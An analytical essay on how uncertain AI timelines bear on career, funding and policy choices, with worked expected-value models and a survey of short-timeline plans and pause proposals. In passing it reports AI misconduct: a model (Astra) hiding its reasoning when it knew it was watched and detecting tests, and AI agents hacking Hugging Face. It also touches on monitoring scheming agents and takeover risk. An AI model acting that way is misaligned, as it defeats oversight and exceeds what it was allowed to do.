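Training is the better choice, despite a one-in-three chance that it achieves nothing. If new evidence raises the probability of the short horizon above about 40%, and the other two probabilities shrink in proportion, the project becomes the better choice. At 61%, the project scores about 7.0 and training about 3.6.

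Someone who plans for the median date can get this choice wrong. If the short horizon has a 45% probability, the median still falls between three and ten years, where training is worth twice as much as the project. But the project has the higher expected value, at 5.8 compared with 5.0 for training.

Disagreements about dates matter here only when they change the choice. By this calculation, someone who gives the short horizon a 10% probability and someone who gives it 35% should both choose training, so they don't need to settle their disagreement first. Someone who gives it 45% should choose differently, so a disagreement between 35% and 45% does affect what they should do.

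A shortcut for valuing a project whose benefits come only at the end is to multiply its value by the chance that transformative AI has not arrived by then. In *Broad timelines*, Ord estimates that a book takes about five years to have a real impact and gives transformative AI a 1 in 5 chance of arriving sooner, so a book keeps 80% of its value. The illustrative mixture implies a 44% chance of arrival within five years, so the book would keep 56% of its value. To match a quick alternative, it would have to be worth 1.8 times as much before this discount.

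Ord thinks gaps that large between a person's best and second-best options are common. One of his examples is Giving What We Can, which he co-founded in 2009 to encourage people to donate part of their income. More than 10,000 people have joined. However, his examples are all successes, and a planner also has to account for the books and organisations that failed.

### Direct work and work that grows

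In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Ord explained why the best kind of work depends on how far away the danger is. (An existential risk is a threat of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's potential.) Someone who researches a danger decades early may pick the wrong problem, or solve one that others would have solved anyway. Ord calls this nearsightedness and thinks it could make specific research less than a tenth as valuable as the same research done later.

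Other work benefits from an early start. Correcting a field's direction helps more when more of its work is still ahead, and education is useful for more years. New recruits can bring in others, so an hour spent building a movement might produce a hundred hours of work later. Some research also has to be done in sequence, however many people join in, though Ord was least sure how much this matters.

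He assumed that most of the risk from AI was 25 to 35 years away, and concluded that people should spend the following decade mainly on setting direction, building skills and growing the movement, leaving most research on specific risks until afterwards. That decade has passed, and many forecasters now expect AI to automate AI research within the next one, so the same reasoning supports much more research on specific risks. Over three years, a movement that grows 20% a year becomes only 1.7 times as large, which leaves little time for recruits to contribute more work than it took to recruit them.

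### The case for extra weight on short horizons

People who agree on the probabilities can still disagree about how much anyone can achieve under each horizon, often called leverage. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, argues that leverage is higher if AI comes soon, because only people working now can prepare for an early arrival, while many more will have a chance to prepare for a late one.

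His model starts from the fact that nobody knows how hard it is to make AI safe, even to within a few factors of ten. He therefore assumes that the chance of success rises with the logarithm of the total work *r* done before the deadline. One more unit of work then adds an amount proportional to 1/*r*, so it counts for more if AI comes soon and fewer people have worked on the problem. The value of work aimed at an early arrival (*S*, for soon), compared with work aimed at a later one (*L*), is

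$$\frac{v_S}{v_L} = \frac{p_S}{p_L} \times \frac{n_S}{n_L} \times \frac{r_L}{r_S}$$

where *p* is the probability of each case and *n* measures how well today's work will fit the problem when it comes. Cotton-Barratt asked researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute for estimates. The medians were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which multiply to 3.3. Work aimed at an early arrival was therefore worth about three times as much, although the researchers thought an early arrival only about a fifth as likely as a later one.

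The result depends on the assumption that work done today doesn't change how much work others do later. In Cotton-Barratt's alternative model, today's work attracts more work, so a 1% increase now means 1% more at every later date. On a logarithmic scale, 1% adds the same amount whenever the deadline falls, so an early deadline no longer has an advantage. The comparison then depends only on the ratio of probabilities multiplied by how much more work people have already done on the later problem. The median estimates give 0.22 × 3, or 0.66, which favours the later problem.

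Cotton-Barratt expects the truth to lie between the two models. The estimates also varied widely, from 1.4 to 30 for the ratio of total work, so using a different researcher's numbers could reverse the conclusion.

He counted any arrival within 20 years as soon, which covers most of the dates now debated, but his formula works with any dividing line. If the chance of arrival is 34% within three years and 66% later, and today's work fits both cases equally well, work aimed at the short horizon is worth more when a later arrival would leave time for more than about twice as much work in total. If the total grows 20% a year, it will be 3.6 times as large in ten years as in three, which favours the short horizon. If it grows 10% a year, it will be 1.9 times as large, and the two kinds of work are about equally valuable.

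Greenblatt of Redwood Research gives other reasons to favour short horizons, in a comment that Ord discusses in the July 2026 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Where AGI timelines go wrong*. Work is easier to design for a near future that resembles the present, and he thinks an early arrival would be more dangerous, so there would be more risk to reduce. He also expects work aimed at short horizons to stay useful if AI takes longer.

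That last claim alone could determine which option is better. In the worked example, the project is worth 4 and 1 under the two longer horizons. Changing those values to 6 and 4, with the probabilities unchanged, raises its expected value from 4.9 to 6.6, above training's 6.0.

If transformative AI doesn't arrive early, safety researchers who prepared for an early arrival can move on to other problems, but policy work designed around today's politicians and companies may lose most of its value. By 2035, according to *Broad timelines*, the US will have held two more presidential elections and other companies may lead the field. American export controls may have pushed China into building a strong chip industry, and unemployment could have made strict regulation of AI popular.

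### The case against

A short horizon also leaves less time to change anything. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) compares scenarios in which AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. With more time, money can earn returns, researchers can train other researchers, and people can work out which problems matter most.

Forethought also objects that people usually count only how far they can reduce the risk of AI taking over. The benefit of doing so is

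$$\text{reduction in takeover risk} \times \text{value of the future without a takeover}$$

and the second factor changes with the date. Forethought estimates that the future without a takeover is worth 30% to 50% more if automation comes in 2035 than if it comes in 2027, mainly because a very early and rapid transition is more likely to leave a handful of people in control. It also rates the 2035 case above the 2045 case, in which it expects authoritarian governments to have more influence.

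Someone who could reduce takeover risk by 1 percentage point in the 2035 case would therefore have to reduce it by 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 case to do as much good. Forethought thinks experienced researchers and policymakers could plausibly do this, because there would be no time to train anyone to replace them. Funders probably can't, because few projects could make good use of tens of billions of dollars by 2027. With more time, funders could build up new organisations and perhaps hire large numbers of AI workers.

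Forethought favours horizons of more than ten years for work that would improve the future only if AI doesn't take over, such as preventing a coup by people who control AI. This is because Forethought thinks AI is less likely to take over if it arrives later.

Forethought calls this a rough research note, and its percentages are judgements about very uncertain matters. Its most useful result is that leverage depends on who is acting. An experienced safety researcher has good reason to give short horizons extra weight, while a foundation with a large endowment or a student who can't yet contribute has much less reason to. Ord responds similarly to Greenblatt, accepting nearly all of his points but saying that they don't apply to some people, such as someone with a 50% chance of reaching a senior government post on AI by 2035.

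### Splitting a community's effort

One person usually has to choose one horizon, because a half-finished doctorate and a half-finished project may together achieve less than either would if finished. A community can work on both, and has reason to, because the first few people to work on a problem usually make the most difference.

Suppose that 100 people divide themselves between work for the short horizon, $x_S$, and work for later ones, $x_L$. If returns are logarithmic, as in Cotton-Barratt's model, and success matters equally in both cases, they should maximise

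$$p_S \ln x_S + p_L \ln x_L$$

One more person adds $p_S/x_S$ if they work on the short horizon and $p_L/x_L$ if they work on the long one. The best split makes these equal, so each horizon's share of people matches its probability. Out of 100 people, 34 should work on the short horizon if its probability is 34%, and 61 should if it is 61%. If success under the short horizon counted double, the 34 would become 51.

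A small change in the forecast therefore has a small effect on the community, even when it reverses an individual's choice. Raising the forecast from 39% to 42% moves three people in a hundred. But if all 100 used the researcher's table separately, they would all choose the project at 42% and all choose training at 39%, which would leave nobody preparing for an early arrival that the community considered quite likely.

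Each person should therefore consider what the others are doing. If 80 of the 100 already work on the short horizon, a newcomer who gives that horizon a 34% chance would add almost eight times as much by working on later ones instead. Even a newcomer who gives it 61% would add 2.6 times as much. These ratios leave out people who have yet to start work on later horizons. About 135 of them would have to join before the newcomer who gives the short horizon 34% could add as much by working on it.

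Nobody seems to know how much effort now goes to each horizon. Ord suspects that people already working on AI risks are betting on an early arrival rather than just hedging against one, but he admits that it is hard to see everything they are working on. He thinks governments make the opposite mistake, giving too little weight to an early arrival, and that theirs is the bigger mistake. An organisation that allocates money or gives career advice might learn more from counting who is working on what than from revising the forecast again.

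The numbers also don't account for differences between people. Ord told 80,000 Hours that a government may need to prepare for every plausible date, but that individuals should mostly specialise. People well placed to do useful work now should carry on, as should anyone with an unusual chance to build an institution that will matter in eight years. Only people with equally good options for both horizons need to consider whether short-horizon or long-horizon work has the greater shortage of people.

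### When waiting for information pays

Ord warns governments not to wait until the arrival date of transformative AI is clear, because by then they will only have time to react hastily. Waiting for a particular piece of evidence can make more sense if it will arrive soon and could change the decision. Anthropic's benchmark scores through April 2027 might be such evidence, because they should show whether the company's progress is still accelerating.

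Suppose the researcher will learn within a year whether the evidence from the earlier updating example has appeared. If it has, the probability of the short horizon rises to 61% and the project is better. If it hasn't, the probability falls to 20% and training is better. Choosing after seeing the result has an expected value of just under 7.2, compared with 6.0 for committing to training today, so the information adds about 1.1 if waiting loses nothing.

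Waiting is rarely free. Assume that a year's delay costs the project a third of its value under the short horizon, and costs training a tenth of its value under every horizon. Assume too that a year spent on an option the researcher then abandons achieves nothing:

| Plan | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Commit to training now | 6.0 |
| Do nothing for a year, then choose | 6.0 |
| Start training, switch to the project if the result appears | 6.5 |
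| Start the project, switch to training if the result does not appear | 6.7 |

Doing nothing for a year wastes all the benefit of the information. The best plan starts with the project, even though training initially looked better, because the project loses more from delay. If a year's delay reduced the value of training by more than about 14%, starting with training would be better. Both switching plans assume that the researcher can switch. Someone who would lose a university place, or feel unable to leave a new organisation after a year, should put less weight on this calculation.

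Someone who starts with a 10% probability of the short horizon has no reason to wait. The same result would raise that probability only to 25%, below the 40% at which they would switch, so they would choose training either way.

Funders face the same problem when they decide whether to spend or save. Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* modelled this decision in 2022 and favoured spending more straight away, even though rapid growth in funding seemed a strong reason to save. It estimated that funding linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources, grew by roughly 37% a year from 2015 to 2021, a rate that doubles money in little more than two years. That growth was less secure than it looked, because the FTX Foundation, one of the funders named in the analysis, collapsed later in 2022 along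 with the cryptocurrency exchange that had financed it.

### Actions that help whenever AI arrives

Another way to deal with uncertainty is to look for an action that does fairly well under every horizon. In the worked example, a third option might be worth 6 under the short and middle horizons and 5 under the long one. Its expected value is 5.6, higher than the project's but lower than training's. It is the best of the three only if the probability of the short horizon is between about 38% and 44%. An all-round action therefore has to be nearly as good as the specialised ones to be worth choosing for its reliability.

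The most likely candidates are resources that people can redirect, such as money, political influence and committed supporters. Ord points out that poor foresight undermines these less than it undermines specific research, because people can apply them to whatever turns out to matter. But people still have to turn them into something useful before transformative AI arrives, so a large reserve that nobody can use quickly is of little use under a short horizon.

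Emergency plans may also be useful on either horizon. Ord compares the problem to that of a town near a volcano, where some experts expect an eruption within a year and others in ten years or more. The town can write an evacuation plan at once, and the plan will help whenever the volcano erupts. Earthworks to divert the lava take years, so if the town doesn't start them now, it will waste time it could have used if the eruption comes late.

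*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) applies similar reasoning to AI. It argues that people cannot leave every problem for superintelligent AI to solve, because some problems will arrive before it does and some solutions, such as agreements to share power, are feasible only before then. It recommends steps such as building AI tools that help people make decisions and removing rules that needlessly stop governments from using advanced AI. These steps would be useful under any horizon if people could finish them in time. But reforming a government can take as long as the researcher's training, so it may have almost no value under a three-year horizon.

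### Regret as a guide

Ord told 80,000 Hours that people choose short projects partly because they fear feeling like "a chump". A writer whose book is being printed when transformative AI arrives would bitterly regret the years spent on it. Ord thinks this fear leads people to reject plans with a higher expected value, and he says no textbook on rationality recommends choosing that way.

The worked example can test his objection. The regret from an action is the difference between what it achieves and what the best available action would have achieved under the same horizon:

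| Horizon | Project | Training | All-round action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 3 years | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| 3 to 10 years | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Over 10 years | 9 | 0 | 5 |
| **Largest regret** | 9 | 10 | 5 |
| **Average regret, weighted by probability** | 4.5 | 3.4 | 3.8 |

If the researcher can choose only between the project and training, they avoid the largest regret by choosing the project, but they give up almost a fifth of the expected value. If the all-round action is also available, choosing it gives the smallest worst-case regret and gives up only 0.4 of expected value.

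Textbooks on decision theory do describe a rule of this kind, minimax regret, for people who have no probabilities. But anyone who follows it ignores the forecast, because the largest regrets in the table would be the same whether the short horizon had a 1% or a 99% chance. With a 5% chance of the short horizon, they would still choose the all-round action and give up 3.2 out of a possible 8.7. Ord's objection therefore holds for anyone with even a rough idea of the probabilities.

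Average regret does not cause this problem, because it subtracts each action's expected value from the same total and so always ranks actions in the same order as expected value does. Regret distorts a decision only when people fear one kind of mistake more than another, and the kind they fear can change. In 2015, Cotton-Barratt thought people were avoiding work aimed at early arrival because it would probably look like a waste of time afterwards. Ord now sees people avoiding long projects that they fear AI will overtake.

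Dread of an early arrival can also be a sign that the values in the table are wrong. Someone may feel that being unprepared would be far worse than wasting a few years, because losing control of AI could be permanent. This concern belongs in the table as a higher value for the project under the short horizon. Raising that value from 10 to just over 13 is enough to make the project the better choice, with the probability still at 34%.

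## What people have done on the strength of short timelines

In his December 2024 planning guide, Jurkovic advised individuals on how to act if AGI was three years away. He drew on ideas from about 50 participants in small workshops he had led on the question. Other researchers, careers advisers and AI company leaders have since made their own plans, and several of the most recent are based on having only about a year left.

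### Jurkovic's plan for three years

Jurkovic's main rule was to concentrate on whatever has to happen before AGI, because AGI can do the rest. He accepted that some projects produce results only over a longer horizon, but thought people should value them less than they would if AGI were 20 years away. He also advised people to skip intermediate steps. For example, he thought someone planning to spend a year at an ordinary machine-learning company just to get the credentials for a job at an AGI company should consider applying to the AGI company now.

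He expected only a few groups to have much influence, mainly the leading companies, their safety researchers and the US government, and expected outsiders without money, connections or unusual expertise to have little. He told outside researchers to multiply the importance of their work by the chance that a company would use it. A project with an importance of 10 and a 5% chance of adoption scores 0.5, while one with an importance of 3 and a 40% chance scores 1.2. He also suggested asking whether the company's staff would share the work on their internal chat.

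Jurkovic also expected the government to take near-total control of the companies in late 2026, after which safety research would probably require a security clearance. He therefore advised people to avoid drugs, debt, shady acquaintances and unnecessary foreign contacts, and to become the experts officials would think to call. He also advised everyone to set goals for the end of 2025, 2026 and 2027, adjust their investments, and imagine several possible futures so that events would shock them less. He warned against overworking to the point of harming their health, because people would need to be in good shape when AI was advancing fastest.

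His priority for safety research was finding safe ways to hand AI research over to AI agents, and ways to tell whether those agents were scheming against people. He also wanted companies to commit computing power to safety in advance, since a company that used 25% of it for safety might do far better than one that used 0.1%.

Much of this advice does little harm if AGI comes late. The exceptions are skipping training and dropping long projects, which would be mistakes for people who could have contributed much more in the 2030s. The advice about clearances has been the least useful so far, because the government takeover hasn't happened.

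### His plan for one year

On 13 November 2026, Jurkovic published a sequel, *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, with a much shorter deadline. Without a slowdown, he now expects AI to automate much of AI research in 2027, and his median for superintelligence is perhaps early 2028. He thinks that if the leading company fails to make its AI safe in that time, avoiding catastrophe will often require a pause or "aggressive pacing" within 6 to 12 months. Pacing means deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities improve.

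| | December 2024 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed timeline | AGI by the end of 2027 | Superintelligence perhaps by early 2028 |
| Time left to act | 3 years | 6 to 12 months |
| Main aim | Hand AI research over to AI safely | Slow or pause AI development first |
| Outsiders without money or connections | Little influence | Should lobby companies and governments |
| US government | Would take control of the companies | Worth lobbying only after a much worse incident |
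| Technical work | Mostly control of AI agents | Mostly measuring progress and gathering evidence of risk |

Jurkovic thinks most nontechnical people working on AI safety are following plans that won't produce results in time. He wants them to choose one of three options: press AI companies to slow down without government involvement, lobby California for a law or executive order, or lobby Congress or the Trump administration. He recommends the third only if, within six months, there is an incident roughly ten times as severe as the one in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

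In the second plan, Jurkovic no longer assumes that outsiders can do little, and he no longer relies on Washington to step in. He also gives less priority to making automated research safe. He still wants some people to work on alignment and control in case superintelligence does come soon, but he would have outside researchers measure how far companies have automated their research and how they use their computing power. Governments and companies would need those measurements to run a pause. He thinks company staff should help by giving the researchers access and time.

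Jurkovic says he shortened his timeline because of METR's report on Anthropic. His new priorities follow from the shorter timeline, because a method for safely handing over research is no use if it takes three years to develop and the handover happens next year. The first guide already mentioned preparing for a pause, which he now gives higher priority.

The sequel would be a mistake if METR's doubling reflects a temporary burst, because people would have left projects due to produce results in 2029 for a campaign timed to end in 2027. It would also be a mistake if useful alignment research can be done within a year but a pause can't be achieved in that time, because the campaign would have drawn people away from work that could still help.

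### Using the safety methods that already exist

In January 2025, in *What's the short timeline plan?*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, asked AI companies what they would do if AI could replace top AI researchers by about 2027 and no breakthrough in safety came first. He said a plan for that case must at least prevent anyone from stealing the company's most advanced model and ensure that the first AI to greatly speed up safety research is not scheming against its developers.

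Hobbhahn's most urgent measures used existing methods. He wanted companies to keep building models that reason in words people can read, make sure those words reflect the real reasoning, and monitor what the models write. He also wanted them to develop controls that work on a model they don't trust, better tests for scheming, and stronger security. He gave lower priority to work that might take longer, such as understanding a model's internal workings.

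Hobbhahn's plan is a good bet under many timelines, because monitoring and security stay useful if AGI comes late. But it depends on people being able to read a model's reasoning. Rodriguez reports in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* that OpenAI's Astra wrote down much less of its reasoning when testers told it that somebody was reading it. Astra could also tell about half the time that it was being tested. The testers told OpenAI that they couldn't say whether the model was safe, and the company released it anyway. So a company can adopt the measures Hobbhahn wanted and still ignore their results.

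### Changing careers

The careers organisation 80,000 Hours announced in 2025 that it would concentrate on helping the arrival of AGI go well. It thought AGI might well arrive by 2030. By late 2026 its staff were assuming they had much less time. On 30 November Rodriguez, in *It's still up to us in 2027*, urged listeners to switch to AI safety at once, because AI companies might permanently lose control of their models within 12 to 18 months. She used to answer "maybe" when people asked whether they should switch, since many of them were already saving children's lives or sparing animals from cruelty.

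Her appeal extends to people still building skills and credentials for later, such as students. Her window closes between the end of November 2027 and the end of May 2028. A student who graduates in mid-2027 would still have five to eleven months to contribute, while someone starting a two-year master's degree that autumn would finish more than a year too late. A student partway through a degree can reduce the risk by taking a year's leave, if the university allows it. Dropping out for good makes sense only for someone who has a useful job lined up and could manage without the degree if the forecast is wrong.

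If transformative AI takes longer to arrive, the people and animals whom the career-changers would have helped are among those who lose out. Rodriguez says we might have more time, but argues that 2027 could be the last year when most people can make a difference. People who commit for only one year lose less, provided they can return to their old jobs in 2028.

In October, a post listed in 80,000 Hours' *Archive* (2026) gave similar advice to staff at AI companies. It urged them to ask whether their current project was their best chance to delay self-improving AI or to stop it from going disastrously wrong, and to move immediately if it wasn't.

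### How fast to spend money

Funders can shift faster than people, but they can't get the money back if the forecast is wrong. Suppose that grants are useless once transformative AI arrives. If *h* is the hazard rate and *r* is the yearly return on investments, a dollar saved for a year is worth

$$(1-h)(1+r)$$

dollars spent now. With the 13% hazard of the illustrative mixture, saving is better only if investments return more than 15% a year. With a hazard of one third, they would have to return more than 50%.

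This doesn't account for how quickly good projects run out. A funder who doubles this year's grants will usually get less from the second half than from the first, so even a high hazard doesn't justify spending everything at once. In his first guide, Jurkovic expected cash to be useful for opportunities that appear suddenly while AI is taking over research, though he was unsure what use it would have after superintelligence. A funder who agrees should keep a reserve they can spend within days, because a yearly round of grants would be too slow.

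Spending fast is a mistake if transformative AI comes in the 2030s and the funder has no money left for the people working on it then. Later donors may not fill the gap, as the FTX Foundation's collapse in 2022 showed.

### Calls to slow the pace

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop methods for pacing AI. Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* counts 1,224 signatories and reports that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. The employees gave no date, but said the companies believed they could be close to automating AI research. They asked only for the ability to slow down later. That ability would be worth having even if automation took ten years, so the main risk to their plan is that the methods are ready too late.

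By September, company leaders were asking for a slowdown. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wanted voluntary slowdowns to become "commonplace" until the industry had safety standards, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI chief scientist argues for AI research slowdown* (2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI had been advancing extremely fast since about the summer, and that safety work needed time to catch up. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* reports that Sam Altman and Elon Musk agreed with him. The article also expresses doubt that commercial rivals will hold back, and compares them to Boeing, which hid the limitations of its 737 Max while trying to catch up with Airbus.

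Their agreement did not bind anyone. Rodriguez points out that a company that pauses alone can lose customers, investors and researchers to its rivals. OpenAI paused its largest training run for a few weeks to improve security, but its safety rules allow it to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar protections.

Anthropic has since taken some steps on its own. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that the company delayed the first stage of training its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company also moved more than 100 employees from improving capabilities to safety, and now waits 14 days after training a model before using it for research on the next one.

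These delays are short. If a new model makes research 1.5 times as fast, the company loses seven days of progress at the old pace by going fourteen days without it, and could make that up in under five days at the new pace. The wait is more useful for giving people time to examine the model than for slowing research. Researchers can also keep improving algorithms during the six-week delay.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues for limited measures because he thinks the probability of disaster depends on how people build AI, and that careful training, testing and regulation can reduce it. He calls a full pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. If he is wrong about how quickly safety research can catch up, a delay of weeks will achieve very little.

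Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks Amodei is wrong on this point. The AI Futures Project believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the US lead over China. It therefore wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that they are serious, while governments negotiate an international deal. If the talks fail and China seems determined to race, it would have companies restart development as slowly as they can without falling behind. The plan is based on a forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027. It would backfire if China used the pause to catch up and the US noticed too late.

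The Trump administration expects that China won't pause AI development. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

Paul Christiano has a different reason for acting early. According to Zvi's *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, he gives a one-in-three chance that, on the current path, companies will within a year build superintelligence capable of overthrowing the government. He worries that a company that slowed down only after building such a system would find it very hard to stop others from stealing the model or the methods behind it. *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026) therefore argues that we should probably slow down now and use the time to build the security and oversight that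 a later, more important slowdown will need. The argument requires only a substantial chance of superintelligence soon. It fails if companies pause without improving their security, since they would face the same problem when they resumed.

### Betting everything on a pause

Some campaigners think that AI companies should stop even if their rivals continue, and that employees who fear a catastrophe should resign. Scott Alexander supports a global pause but opposes this strategy. According to Zvi's *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, he argues that a pause will probably not happen, so much of our chance of a good outcome depends on companies that take safety seriously. He thinks that if those companies and employees stop working on AI, a good outcome without a pause becomes less likely.

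An illustrative calculation shows where the disagreement lies. Assume that things go well 90% of the time if there is a pause, and that putting everything into stopping doubles the chance of a pause but makes the fallback a fifth less likely to work:

| Strategy | Chance of a pause | Chance the fallback works | Overall chance of a good outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced, promising fallback | 10% | 50% | 54% |
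| Everything on stopping, promising fallback | 20% | 40% | 50% |
| Balanced, poor fallback | 10% | 10% | 18% |
| Everything on stopping, poor fallback | 20% | 8% | 24% |

The balanced strategy is better when the fallback is promising, but not when it is nearly hopeless. So people who agree about politics can still disagree about strategy if they disagree about how hard alignment is. Zvi replies that resigning publicly is an effective way to raise the alarm, and that building something that might kill everyone needs a very strong justification.

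Some people think a pause would be a mistake. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026) argues that AI progress depends on investors' momentum, so a pause would probably lead to a long slump in funding. On this view, never building superintelligence would be worse than running a moderate risk of extinction. The fear of a permanent slump seems exaggerated. Rodriguez notes that people could keep using today's models and finding new uses for them during a slowdown, so the companies would still have revenue and chips when it ended. wolajacy's argument is stronger against a pause with no agreed way to end it.

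### Whether governments can act in time

Jurkovic prefers California mostly because it can act quickly. In autumn 2026, the state's governor proposed powers to shut down a model in an emergency and to cap how much computing power a company gives to AI that does AI research. Wiblin, in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, says such limits must be in place within three to six months, or nine at most, because fully self-improving AI might be possible by the summer of 2027. The governor and the legislature broadly agree on the issue, no president can veto a state law, and the companies could not move all their researchers out of California in a few months.

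California's legislature returns on 7 December, but an ordinary law passed in 2027 would normally take effect only in January 2028, after Wiblin's deadline. An urgent law can take effect immediately if two thirds of both houses vote for it. Democrats hold that many seats, so the plan is possible, but it allows for few defections and no long court fight.

A federal law would be harder to pass. After the November elections, the Democrats will have at least 250 seats in the House of Representatives and 56 in the Senate. Overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so even if every Democrat voted to override, they would need about 40 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks Congress could still pass popular measures soon, such as making companies protect their models from theft.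 Better security would make a later pause safer, as Christiano wants, but it wouldn't slow AI much by itself. Anyone who expects superintelligence by early 2028 therefore has reason to try the companies and California first, while someone whose median forecast is in the 2030s could reasonably spend years on Congress.

### Whether three years is too late

A reader asked Jurkovic why anyone would bother if AGI was so close, arguing that either the outcome was already settled or one person could change the odds by 0.1% at most. Jurkovic answered that short timelines might make progress harder, but that so few people worked on the problem that each new one added a larger share of the total. Jurkovic added that policy work in particular could use many more people.

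His answer works well against the second half of the objection, because a 0.1-percentage-point cut in the chance of human extinction would save 8 million lives in expectation, more than someone could save in almost any other career. The first half is harder to dismiss, since Zvi has not seen any plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if companies build it in 2027. But if the outcome is nearly settled for superintelligence in 2027, that is a reason to try to change the date, as in Jurkovic's second plan, and people should give up only if they think the date is settled too.

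### The cost of being wrong

A community that acts on a short forecast also faces the consequences if the forecast is wrong. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, Tsvi thinks people trying to reduce existential risk already put too much into plans that help only if AGI comes within ten years. A short forecast is quite likely to be wrong even by Lifland and colleagues' estimate, which leaves a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work won't arrive before 2028.

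People can go back to long projects, but they can't recover the missed years, and some will have lost their place. Savings are also hard to rebuild. A 30-year-old who spends $50,000 because timelines look short will have about $275,000 less at 65, assuming a return of 5% a year above inflation. Burnt-out organisers or empty reserves would also leave the community weaker if the real danger came in 2032.

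Credibility is easier to protect. A campaigner who says AI will take over in 2027 will look foolish in 2028 if it hasn't, but one who gives a one-in-three chance, as Christiano does for superintelligence, can explain why that risk was worth acting on. Even so, a pause that works could look like a failure, because the public would have seen no disaster.

Zvi advises planning for both short and longer timelines. He argues that a plan is bad if it needs more time than a 2027 timeline allows, or if it has no fallback should the decisive events come later. By that standard, taking a year's leave from a job is better than resigning, and campaigning for permanent powers to slow AI is better than campaigning for a ban that expires in 2028.

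### Critics who reject the forecasts

Other critics think the plans are based on false premises. The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* that diminishing returns and bottlenecks make self-improving AI unlikely to keep accelerating. METR's report doesn't refute his argument, because an acceleration can last a year and then fade. But his argument is less reassuring about the next three years than about the long run, because even a temporary acceleration, like the one Eth and Davidson calculated, could ruin a plan made for a normal pace of progress.

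Some of the evidence that sceptics relied on in 2025 is already out of date. *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI* pointed to ARC-AGI-2, a reasoning test on which OpenAI's models had scored 0% for years and then less than 5%. A commenter replied that a rise from 0.8% to 4% in about a year is what the start of exponential growth looks like, but admitted that so few points were a poor basis for a forecast. In November 2026, ARC Prize, which runs the test, reported a score of 95.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra. This shows that a run of scores near zero is weak evidence about future progress, though it doesn't show that AGI is near.

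*The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, by the new research organisation STABL, accepts that AI could transform society but expects people and organisations to determine how fast that happens. Even if AI designs drugs quickly, for example, clinical trials will still take years. STABL therefore favours making society more resilient and reforming institutions, alongside alignment research. This work would be valuable if the transformation took decades, but relying on it alone would be a mistake if the main danger arises inside AI companies.

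### Offers to bet

People who doubt short timelines have offered to bet against them. A commenter on Jurkovic's first guide suggested a bet on superintelligence by mid-2029, which Jurkovic declined for the time being, partly because he wasn't sure people would still honour property rights and agreements afterwards. The commenter then offered to pay Jurkovic $10,000 in January 2025 dollars if superintelligence arrived by the end of 2029, according to a Metaculus question, with Jurkovic paying the same amount if it didn't. Jurkovic's median for superintelligence was mid-2029 at the time, so by his own forecast the bet slightly favoured him.

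It was worse than it looked, because money may be worth much less to the winner after superintelligence. Suppose a dollar is then worth only a fraction *k* of what it would be worth otherwise. Someone who gives superintelligence a probability *q* should accept equal stakes only if

$$q > \frac{1}{1+k}$$

If *k* is one half, that means a probability above 67%, and if *k* is one tenth, above 91%. The commenter saw part of the problem and offered to move the date. But with a constant hazard and a median of mid-2029, Jurkovic's probability would not have reached 67% until early 2032.

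The doubter can solve this by paying first. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan gave Eliezer Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI hadn't wiped out humanity by 2030. The bet is close to an ordinary loan at about 5.5% a year above inflation. Some people have suggested that believers in short timelines should borrow from a bank instead. Jurkovic thinks people working on AI safety should probably avoid debt, since it could jeopardize a security clearance.

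Another reader said that if they had $10,000 to spare, they would give it to an AI safety organisation. Someone who expects the next few years to be decisive has good reason to prefer such a donation to any bet that ties up money until 2029, however confident they are of winning.
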